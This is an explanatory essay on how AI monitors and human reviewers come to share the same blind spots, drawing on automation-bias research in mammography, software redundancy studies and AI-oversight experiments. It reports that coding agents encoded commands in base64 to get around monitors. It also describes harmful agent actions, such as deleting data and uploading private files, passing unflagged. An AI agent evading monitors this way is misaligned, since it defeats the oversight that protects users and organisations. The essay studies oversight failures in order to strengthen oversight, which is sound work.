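# Co-adaptation between AI monitors and human reviewers, and the loss of independent oversight

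## How a learning monitor and its reviewers influence each other

Organisations use AI systems to check more material than people could check themselves, such as posts on a social network, medical scans and the actions of other AI systems. A *monitor* is an AI system that examines cases and flags those it judges harmful or wrong. A *reviewer* is a person who judges the same cases, usually with the monitor's verdict in view. Together they should give an organisation two chances to catch each error. But the second check helps only if reviewers notice the monitor's mistakes, and how well they do this can change over time. Reviewers may come to rely on the monitor while the monitor learns from the reviewers. Each then partly repeats the other's judgements, and both can miss an error that a separate human judgement would have caught.

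Researchers have studied parts of this process under names such as automation bias, feedback loops and performative prediction. Most of their studies test one part at a time.

### One round of review and retraining

Suppose a company's AI coding agents (programs that write code, run commands and edit files with little supervision) take 10,000 actions a day. Of these, 100 are harmful, such as deleting data without permission or uploading private files to the public internet. A monitor scores every action for how likely it is to be harmful and flags those that score above a threshold. It flags 80 of the 100 harmful actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions it fails to flag, is 20%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, is 1%.

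Reviewers read every action with the monitor's verdict on screen and decide whether the action is harmful. The company stores each decision as a label, the answer attached to a case in the training data. These are all *assisted labels*, because the reviewer saw the verdict before deciding. A decision made without seeing the verdict would be a *blind label*. Every month the company's engineers retrain the monitor to match the stored labels as closely as possible, and the new version is used on the next month's actions.

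Real systems work much this way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes models that predict whether a post breaks the rules of Facebook or Instagram, and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The technology then learns "from each human decision". *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studied an accounting platform on which a model proposes a category for each transaction, a bookkeeper confirms or corrects it, and the corrections go back into training. Over six months, 483 reviewers made 541,621 of these checks and confirmed the model's proposal in 71% of them.

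OpenAI is the real company most similar to the imaginary coding-agent company. *How we monitor internal coding agents* (2026), a post by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, describes a monitor that covered 99.9% of the firm's internal coding traffic in March 2026 and had access to everything the agent saw and did. Only the more severe cases went to people, within 30 minutes. In the imaginary company, people read everything, which few real companies would pay for. This simplification is useful because it separates the verdict's effect on the reviewer's judgement from its effect on which cases a reviewer sees.

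*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the round mathematically. In round *t*, the model Mₜ gives a verdict Mₜ(x) on a case x. A person sees both and makes a decision, H(x, Mₜ(x)). The firm then chooses the next model, Mₜ₊₁, to minimise the average difference between its outputs and those decisions. This calculation doesn't include the correct answer, Y*, which is often too expensive to find. A correct medical diagnosis, for instance, can take several specialists. The firm therefore treats the human decision as the truth.

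### The two directions of adaptation

Reviewers move towards the monitor through *deference*, adopting its verdict instead of judging the case themselves. This can be sensible. In the example, only 20 of the 9,821 unflagged actions are harmful, about one in 490, so a reviewer who skims them will nearly always be right. *Automation bias* is the narrower tendency to follow an automated verdict even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

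The monitor becomes more like its reviewers by learning to imitate their decisions. Training uses only the decision, and one made after ten minutes of careful reading is recorded the same way as one made at a glance. The monitor therefore learns the reviewers' lapses along with their corrections. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sketches a version of this in which tired overseers' hasty approvals become training signals.

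In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) observed both effects in the laboratory. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad. The same kind of network, trained on the correct answers, was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human labels. The network amplified it because the labels were also noisy. When a picture is a poor guide to its label, a network can improve its score by favouring the more common label. In the extreme case, when the labels were random and 53% of them were "more sad", the network classified every array as more sad.

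A new group then did the task alongside the biased network. On each trial they answered first, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More troublingly, their first answers also shifted, from 50% "more sad" at baseline to an average of 56% during the interaction and 61% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that trial, so their perception of the faces, or at least how they reported it, had changed. If the same happens to reviewers, hiding the monitor's verdict on a single case will not restore the judgement they would have made before they ever worked with the monitor.

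Judging faces at a glance is very different from reading an agent's command history, and the effect may well be weaker when people have time and evidence. Glickman and Sharot also did not train another network on the second group's answers, so their experiment tests each direction of influence once and does not show what happens when the cycle repeats.

### Label feedback and selection feedback

The monitor's verdicts can affect its own training data in two ways. In *label feedback*, the verdicts influence the labels on which the monitor is later trained. Suppose that most of the 20 actions it misses each day are commands that the agent has encoded in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits. (OpenAI found its own agents doing this to get around monitors.) A reviewer sees an unreadable string and no flag, and approves the action. The company then trains the next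 monitor on a harmful action labeled "harmless".

In *selection feedback*, the monitor's verdicts determine which cases people examine, and so which cases enter the training data. If the company sent its reviewers only the 179 flagged actions, even alert reviewers would never judge the 20 that the monitor missed. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes a mild everyday form, in which technology ranks posts so that review teams see the most important ones first. Sinha and Pandey calculated what could happen with stronger selection, if bookkeepers saw only the 20% of transactions on which the model was least likely to be right and the platform accepted the rest automatically. In that case, 29.1% of the corrections that bookkeepers had actually made were to transactions that nobody would have seen.

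*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback loops described in 24 earlier papers. Selection feedback matches its "ML model feedback loop". For example, a hiring algorithm learns only about the people the firm hired, and a policing algorithm learns only about crime in the neighbourhoods that officers patrolled. By the paper's definition, this loop disappears if every case enters the data regardless of the decision, as every case does at the coding-agent company.

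Label feedback doesn't fit exactly into their scheme. The closest match is the outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the event itself. For example, a lender predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In label feedback, the event stays the same and only the record of it is wrong. A reviewer's label doesn't change whether an agent wiped a database. Sühr and colleagues make the same distinction between their model and earlier work on performative prediction, which studies predictions that alter what they predict. The distinction is encouraging because, when only the record is wrong, someone who re-examines the case can in principle still discover the mistake.

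### What independence means

A monitor and a reviewer are independent to the extent that each can catch the other's errors. People easily confuse this with accuracy. Suppose two reviewers judge the same day's 100 harmful actions without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Reviewer A misses 20 and reviewer B misses 30, so A is more accurate. But the monitor misses the same 20 actions as A, and only 6 of those are among B's misses. B therefore catches 14 harmful actions that the monitor let through, while A catches none. The monitor also flags B's other 24 misses, so B can look at those again. The *conditional miss rate*, the share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer also misses, is 100% for A and 30% for B. The chance that the monitor and a reviewer both miss the same action depends on this rate, which cannot be inferred from the reviewer's overall accuracy.

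Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they can recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. They worry mainly about people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. A reviewer who defers to the monitor has the opposite problem, because they still have the authority and the means to block an action but no longer know when to do it.

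Organisational separation does not guarantee independence either, as software engineers recognised long ago. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which deals with the Space Shuttle's flight software, divides a checking team's independence into technical, managerial and financial. Managerial and financial independence depend on who directs the team and who controls its budget. Technical independence requires the team to form its own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, and this "fresh viewpoint" is what allows it to find the subtle errors. An outside firm with its own management and a protected budget could have full managerial and financial independence, but it would still lack technical independence if its staff read every action with the monitor's verdict on screen. The National Academies also ask checkers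 to test separately any tools they share with the developers, in case a shared tool hides errors from both, and a verdict on a reviewer's screen is a shared tool in this sense.

### Benign and harmful convergence

Growing agreement between the monitor and its reviewers can be a good sign or a bad one. Suppose the company's reviewers start out careful and correct every error the monitor makes, which is 20 misses and 99 false alarms a day. They agree with the monitor on 9,881 of 10,000 actions, or 98.8%. Some months later, agreement has reached 100%. The monitor may have learned from the corrections and stopped making errors. This is benign convergence, in which the two agree because both are right. Or the reviewers may have stopped checking while the monitor is no better than before, so that 20 harmful actions go through every day with human approval. This is harmful convergence. The agreement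 rate is the same in both cases. The monitor would flag 100 actions a day in the first case and 179 in the second, but a company that does not know how many actions are harmful cannot tell which number is right.

The change was also small. Agreement differs by only 1.2 percentage points between a reviewer who catches everything and one who catches nothing, because nearly all the cases are easy and harmless.

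Other data on reviewers' behaviour do not settle the matter. Sinha and Pandey scored reviewers' expertise from review time, consistency and how seldom they revised their own decisions. They then looked at whether a reviewer's corrections survived, meaning that no other reviewer later overturned them. They divided the reviewers who rarely revised themselves into groups by survival. In one group 99.2% of corrections survived, and in another only 5.2% did. The group whose corrections were usually overturned had the higher expertise score, 76.2 against 70.1. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival is an imperfect test because it depends on the other reviewers' judgement. If all of them deferred to the same model, its mistakes would rarely be overturned. Survival also covers only corrections, so it can't show how many of the confirmations, which made up 71% of checks, were verified and how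 many were accepted without scrutiny.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot distinguish a downward spiral from continuous improvement without some effort to measure the truth. Asking the reviewers may not help much. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, and working with a biased one pulled their estimates towards its bias. The two effects were equally large relative to baseline, but people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

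### A fixed tool, a changing world and the loop

People also defer to tools that never learn. If the company stopped retraining its monitor and the reviewers copied every verdict, 20 harmful actions would pass each day for as long as the agents behaved the same way. A test set of correctly labelled cases from before the launch would reveal the problem at any time. With retraining, the errors can change. Their number may shrink if reviewers catch some of them, but catching few may lead to *error amplification*, the growth of a model's errors over successive updates because earlier errors became labels. If the company draws its test cases from the same stored decisions, the standard for measuring errors changes too, and a monitor that reproduces its reviewers' mistakes gets a perfect score.

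A monitor can also get worse for reasons unrelated to its reviewers. If the company switches to a newer coding agent whose harmful actions look different, the daily misses might rise from 20 to 35. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish such outside changes from those a model causes. Their medical examples are an ageing population, which changes the patients whether or not a hospital uses a model, and a triage system that alters when patients arrive. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls changes from other sources intrinsic drift and changes caused by a model performative drift, and notes that a system can have both. Label feedback is also a change caused by the model, although it shifts the labels rather than the actions.

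The cause determines whether retraining an out-of-date monitor on recent labels will work. Retraining helps if the reviewers recognise the new harmful actions when they see them. If they defer to the monitor, they label the 35 missed actions "harmless", and the retrained monitor learns to let them pass.

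## What a second, independent check is worth

The harm from deference depends on how much the reviewer's own judgement was worth. Engineers who design backup systems have methods for calculating this, and *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies them to breast screening. A computer aid marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a specialist known as a reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The calculation differs depending on whether the reader searches the X-ray alone before looking at the marks or looks at both together.

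### Joint misses and covariance

Suppose the coding-agent company has improved its monitor, which now misses 10 of the day's 100 harmful actions. A reviewer who judges the same actions without seeing the monitor's verdicts misses 20. The company stops an action if the monitor flags it or the reviewer rejects it, so a harmful action goes through only when both miss it. If the reviewer does as well on the monitor's misses as on the other harmful actions, they miss 20% of those 10. Adding the reviewer then cuts the number of harmful actions that go through from 10 to 2, even though the reviewer misses twice as many as the monitor does.

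For two checks made separately, Strigini and colleagues write the chance of a joint miss as a product plus a correction:

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two sets of misses overlap beyond chance. It is zero when the misses are independent, positive when the monitor and the reviewer tend to miss the same actions, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. Researchers often report the correlation instead, which is the covariance divided by √(m(1 − m) × r(1 − r)), where m and r are the two miss rates. The correlation always lies between −1 and 1. In the example, the divisor is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.12.

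With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.06 and the chance of a joint miss is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Now 8 harmful actions go through instead of 2. The reviewer still misses 20 in total, but 8 of these are among the 10 that the monitor missed, so the conditional miss rate rises from 20% to 80%.

A correlation of 0.5 is high for these miss rates, because the maximum possible is 0.67, at which point the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a paper on pairs of AI overseers, gives the general limits. The joint error rate cannot exceed the error rate of the better overseer, and it falls below the product of the two rates only if the errors are negatively correlated. For the company, this means between 2 and 10 joint misses a day, unless the reviewer is especially good at catching the actions the monitor misses.

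### How a better monitor can make a worse system

Suppose the engineers improve the monitor again, cutting its misses from 10 to 5. If the conditional miss rate stayed at 20%, joint misses would fall from 2 to 1. If it rose to 80%, joint misses would rise to 4, so twice as many harmful actions would go through even though the monitor missed half as many.

The reviewer's miss rate can stay the same. Before the improvement, the reviewer misses 2 of the monitor's 10 misses and 18 of the 90 actions it flags. Afterwards, the reviewer misses 4 of its 5 misses and 16 of the 95 it flags, so the total is 20 both times. A manager who tracked the two miss rates separately would see an improvement in the monitor and no change in the reviewer.

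Fixing old errors doesn't by itself increase joint misses. If the engineers fixed only errors that the reviewer was already catching, the same 2 joint misses would remain. For joint misses to rise, the new monitor has to make new errors on actions the reviewer also misses, or the reviewer has to start missing actions they used to catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes both possibilities for doctors who work with language models. It calls the result complementarity drift, in which a model improves on average but becomes less useful as a second check.

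### When the reviewer alone decides

Stopping every flagged action is expensive. With a false positive rate of 1%, the company would block 99 harmless actions a day, including those that a reviewer could clear at a glance. Many systems therefore leave the decision to a person, as breast screening does. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that readers would really keep their own search separate from the aid's marks, so they set out a second calculation that makes no such assumption:

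P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The system now misses whatever the reader misses, so the aid can help only by changing what the reader does.

With the monitor that misses 10 harmful actions, a reviewer who ignores it misses 20% of the 90 flagged actions and 20% of the other 10, or 20 in total, the same as with no monitor. A reviewer who copies every verdict misses the same 10 as the monitor. A reviewer who rejects 95% of the harmful actions it flags and still catches 80% of those it misses will miss 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. So the reviewer does best by taking flags seriously while still reading the unflagged actions properly. The improved monitor can backfire under this rule too. If it misses 5 actions and the reviewer misses 80% of those, the reviewer misses 4.75 + 4 =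 8.75 actions in total instead of 6.5.

In their example, Strigini and colleagues divide cancers into easy and difficult ones. They chose numbers of a realistic size instead of using measured ones.

| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Aid misses | Reader misses when the aid succeeds | Reader misses when the aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

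The reader and the aid together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the aid's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, even though nine in ten cancers are easy. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, because the reader's result depends more on the aid's when the cancer is difficult. When the aid misses a cancer, the reader's miss rate is 50 percentage points higher for difficult cancers but only 4 points higher for easy ones. Even with a perfect aid, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because readers also miss cancers that the aid has marked.

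These sums assume that readers behave the same way after the aid improves. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might unconsciously become less attentive if the aid seemed more dependable. If readers began to miss 14.3% of the easy cancers that the aid marks, instead of 14%, the improvement would bring no benefit on easy cancers. But cancers are so rare in screening that readers might never notice the improvement. Alberdi and colleagues later tested how readers respond when the aid misses a cancer.

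The 50-point gap may not measure deference, because some cancers in the difficult group may be nearly invisible to both the reader and the aid. The reader would miss those with or without the aid.

### Why blind reviewers can still fail with the monitor

Hiding the monitor's verdict keeps it from influencing the reviewer on that case, but it doesn't make hard cases easier. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 harmful actions are plain commands and 20 are encoded. The monitor misses 2 of the plain ones and 8 of the encoded ones. The reviewer, working blind, misses 8 of the plain ones and 12 of the encoded ones. Overall, the monitor still misses 10 and the reviewer 20, and multiplying those rates predicts that 2 actions will get past both. But even if their misses are independent within each group, about 5 will get past both, 0.2 plain and 4.8 encoded. The reviewer therefore misses 50% of the actions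 the monitor misses, even before any deference begins.

The classic evidence for this effect comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer, in the hope that the programs will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

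Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

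One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at a chosen point is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The first program was therefore useless as a check on the second's failures from this fault, even though its author had worked separately.

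Knight and Leveson tested one small program and cautioned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding held up in a recent repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

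Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on 224 programming problems. Groups of five AI-written programs achieved only 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if they had failed independently. A second check can therefore be well worth having even if it isn't independent, but multiplying the two checks' failure rates will exaggerate its value.

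### How much people and AI systems overlap

A person and an AI system differ more than two programmers do, so their errors may overlap less. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses this difference to answer researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour calculates that if a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 30%, only 6% will get past both, so even a mediocre system makes the laboratory much safer. People overlook hazards because they are tired, distracted or used to them, and a language model has none of these problems. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI system, but holds that they stay "largely uncorrelated" when the system only advises or audits.

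Radpour's paper does not measure the correlation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions that included spotting unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three people for each question. Without AI help, these groups of three were wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested whether people and models could recognise synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and single models and 0.66 to 0.84 between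 models. People are therefore a more independent check on an AI model than another model is, though still far from fully independent.

With correlations between 0.26 and 0.41, Radpour's pair would miss about 11% to 14% of hazards, roughly twice the 6% in the paper. That is still better than the person's 20%, so the basic argument holds, but the benefit is much smaller. The true figure for laboratories could be lower, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. Lapses from tiredness can happen on any case, so they may well be nearly independent of a model's errors. But Radpour's calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, which won't always happen.

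Advice from an AI model can also increase the overlap between its errors and those of human reviewers. Shi and colleagues showed other groups three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw the suggestions. Accuracy on all questions was almost the same, at 62.5% without suggestions and 61.7% with them. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, the miss rate was 10.3% without suggestions and 18.8% with them. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of this. Still, the results are consistent with people deferring to the model, even though it was only an adviser.

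### When the pair does better than either alone

A low joint miss rate is not enough to show that a pair works well, since a company could eliminate misses by blocking everything. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count errors of both kinds and ask when the final decision is more accurate than both the person and the AI system. In their setting, the person makes a judgement, sees the AI system's answer and then decides. If the final decision always follows the shared answer when the two agree, the pair beats both members exactly when two conditions hold:

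- **Human correction:** when the person and the AI system disagree and the final decision follows the person, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when they disagree and the final decision follows the AI system, it is right more often than wrong.

Under the agreement rule, the final decision differs from the AI system's answer only when the person disagreed and the decision followed the person. Each such case gains a correct answer if the person was right and loses one if they were wrong. The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI system only if the gains outnumber the losses, a condition called human correction. The same reasoning with the roles reversed shows that the pair is more accurate than the person only if there is algorithmic correction. A reviewer who always adopts the monitor's verdict never disagrees with it, so there is no human correction and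 the pair can be no more accurate than the monitor.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies of doctors using real or simulated AI systems. The doctors and the AI system together did better than either alone in only three of the studies. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system makes people less willing to correct it.

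Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In those four studies, when doctors were right at first and the AI system was wrong, the doctors gave up their answer in only 9% to 15% of cases. When the doctors were wrong and the AI system was right, they kept their wrong answer in 59% to 84% of cases. These pairs failed mainly because doctors were too reluctant to change their minds. One reason may be that they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's, which reviewers at the coding-agent company don't have to do.

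The same counts show that how much the errors of doctors and AI systems overlap varies between tasks. In a small study of spinal X-rays, the doctors' first judgements were wrong on 22% of the cases that the AI system got wrong and 21% of those it got right, so their errors were almost independent of the system's. In a much larger study, 21 specialists judged 504 videos of growths in the bowel. Their first judgements were wrong on 48% of the cases that the AI system got wrong and 14% of those it got right.

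The bowel specialists' overall error rate fell from 23% to 20% after they saw the AI system's answers. But on the cases the AI system got wrong, their error rate rose from 48% to 58%, so the share of all cases that both got wrong rose from 13% to 16%.

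## Why reviewers defer, and whether deference grows with use

The bowel specialists did worse after seeing the AI system's answer in the cases where a human check mattered most. Errors like these come in two kinds. An *error of commission* means following a wrong verdict, for example by blocking a harmless action because the monitor flagged it. An *error of omission* means failing to act because the monitor gave no warning, for example by approving an encoded command that the reviewer would have questioned without the monitor. Errors of omission are more dangerous for the coding-agent company because they let harmful actions through. They are also harder to discover, because someone whose harmless work is blocked will probably complain, while an upload of private files may never be noticed.

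### When the monitor gives no warning

Breast screening provides the most detailed evidence on errors of omission. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays), 30 of them with cancer. They deliberately included 20 cancers that a computer aid had missed. The aid had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers judged all 60 cases while seeing the aid's marks. They knew the aid from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two-thirds.

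On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, which was lower than the researchers had expected. The cancers might have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same cases without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the marks | Correct decisions without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
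| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers, though some of these may have been impossible for anyone to see. Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers judged from their answers that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding those six narrows the overall gap to 61% against 73%, and the gap on unmarked cancers to 33% against 54%.

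Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones. The table also shows that the aided readers did 9 points worse on the cancers that the aid had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. This could be chance, but the aided group may have been less inclined to recall any patient, which would also explain its better results on healthy cases. If so, the missing marks account for perhaps 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers.

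The earlier trial avoids this problem, because its 50 readers judged the same 180 cases both with and without the aid, in random order. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, counted the decisions that changed. On cancers the aid had marked correctly, 147 decisions improved with the aid and 113 got worse. On cancers it had missed, 73 improved and 89 got worse. The aid's errors therefore influenced readers, but much less than the 2004 comparison suggests. The gains and losses partly offset each other, which helps explain why the trial found no significant effect on average.

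A later analysis of the same trial suggests that the losses occurred mainly among the best readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, estimated that the aid raised the share of easier cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered the share of difficult cancers recalled by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, and people picked for an excellent first score tend to do less well the next time, although they doubt that this explains much of the result. If the pattern is real, the aid could weaken independent oversight, because the best readers are the most likely to catch what it misses.

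Modern AI systems miss fewer cancers but seem to have a similar effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British screening programme to judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The same people did both readings, so a difference between groups cannot explain the fall.

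However, these readers did not simply obey the system. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with it and 21% without it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie shows one such case in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. After the AI system flagged three areas with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, two readers did. The low scores may have reassured them. As in 2004, readers with the aid were less ready to recall healthy women, even where it had placed a false mark. Readers' performance on cancers the system missed may have fallen partly because of this general reluctance, rather than because those particular cases had no flag.

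### When the monitor gives a wrong answer

The aids in these studies marked places on an image and left the reader to interpret them. An AI system that states a conclusion may influence people more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

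RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Accuracy fell even in the most experienced group, from 82.3% to 45.5%, though that group had only five people, with more than 15 years of practice on average.

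These effects are among the largest in the field, but they come from comparing wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Radiologists who use a real system for months can learn where it fails, while those in the study had only ten correct examples to judge it by.

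### How a verdict changes a reviewer's judgement

One explanation is anchoring. People often start an estimate from a figure they have just seen and adjust it too little. The monitor's verdict gives reviewers such a starting point. If anchoring were the whole explanation, reviewers who formed their own judgment before seeing the verdict should defer to it much less.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology tested both orders. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the wrong rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after reaching their own judgement, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%. The second figure is clearer evidence of influence,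 because these radiologists had already reached the correct answer. It is also far above the 9% to 15% that Campagner and colleagues found in the four studies where the AI system was stronger than the doctors. The small size of the shift may explain the difference, since people can easily persuade themselves that an adjacent category is correct.

Reviewers also search less where the monitor has flagged nothing. In an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, so this can be a good use of attention, but it becomes a problem when the cancer is outside the flagged areas. The ten readers in Taib and colleagues' study looked at slightly fewer points per second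 on cancers that the AI system had missed when they had AI support than when they worked alone (0.44 compared with 0.47).

That is a reduction of only 6%, which seems too small to explain why detection fell by almost half. To explain the rest, Alberdi and colleagues proposed a second process, in which a reader notices something ambiguous, sees that the aid has not marked it and decides that it must be harmless. At the coding-agent company, a reviewer might stop at an odd command, find no flag and conclude that the agent must have had a good reason. Making reviewers read for longer would not help much with this kind of error.

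Experience with a good monitor builds trust, because a reviewer can approve hundreds of unflagged actions in a row without reading them and make no mistake. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, though they had no comparison group that started with errors. How people hear about a system's accuracy also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers classified tissue samples by colour with advice from an AI system. Those who had heard that 20% of the advice was wrong made errors 13% of the time on samples where it misled people, compared with 20% for those who had heard that 80% was correct and 29% for those who had heard nothing.

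People's stated trust in an AI system may be a poor guide to whether they defer to it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, whether or not they thought the system was reliable. They then judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their deference had influenced the evidence that might have shown them the mistake.

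Workload also encourages deference. If it takes 30 seconds to read an action properly, reading the 9,821 unflagged actions would take about 82 hours of work every day. Encoded commands would take longer because someone has to decode them, and they are also the actions on which the monitor most needs help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

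Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A monitor that works well makes harmful actions rarer among the actions it leaves unflagged. At the coding-agent company, they are about five times rarer among unflagged actions than among all actions.

Finally, a reviewer may feel less responsible when a machine has already checked the case. If the reviewer relies on the monitor to catch harmful actions and the engineers rely on the reviewer, nobody carefully examines the actions the monitor misses. Dratsch suggested in the press release that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

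### When deferring is rational

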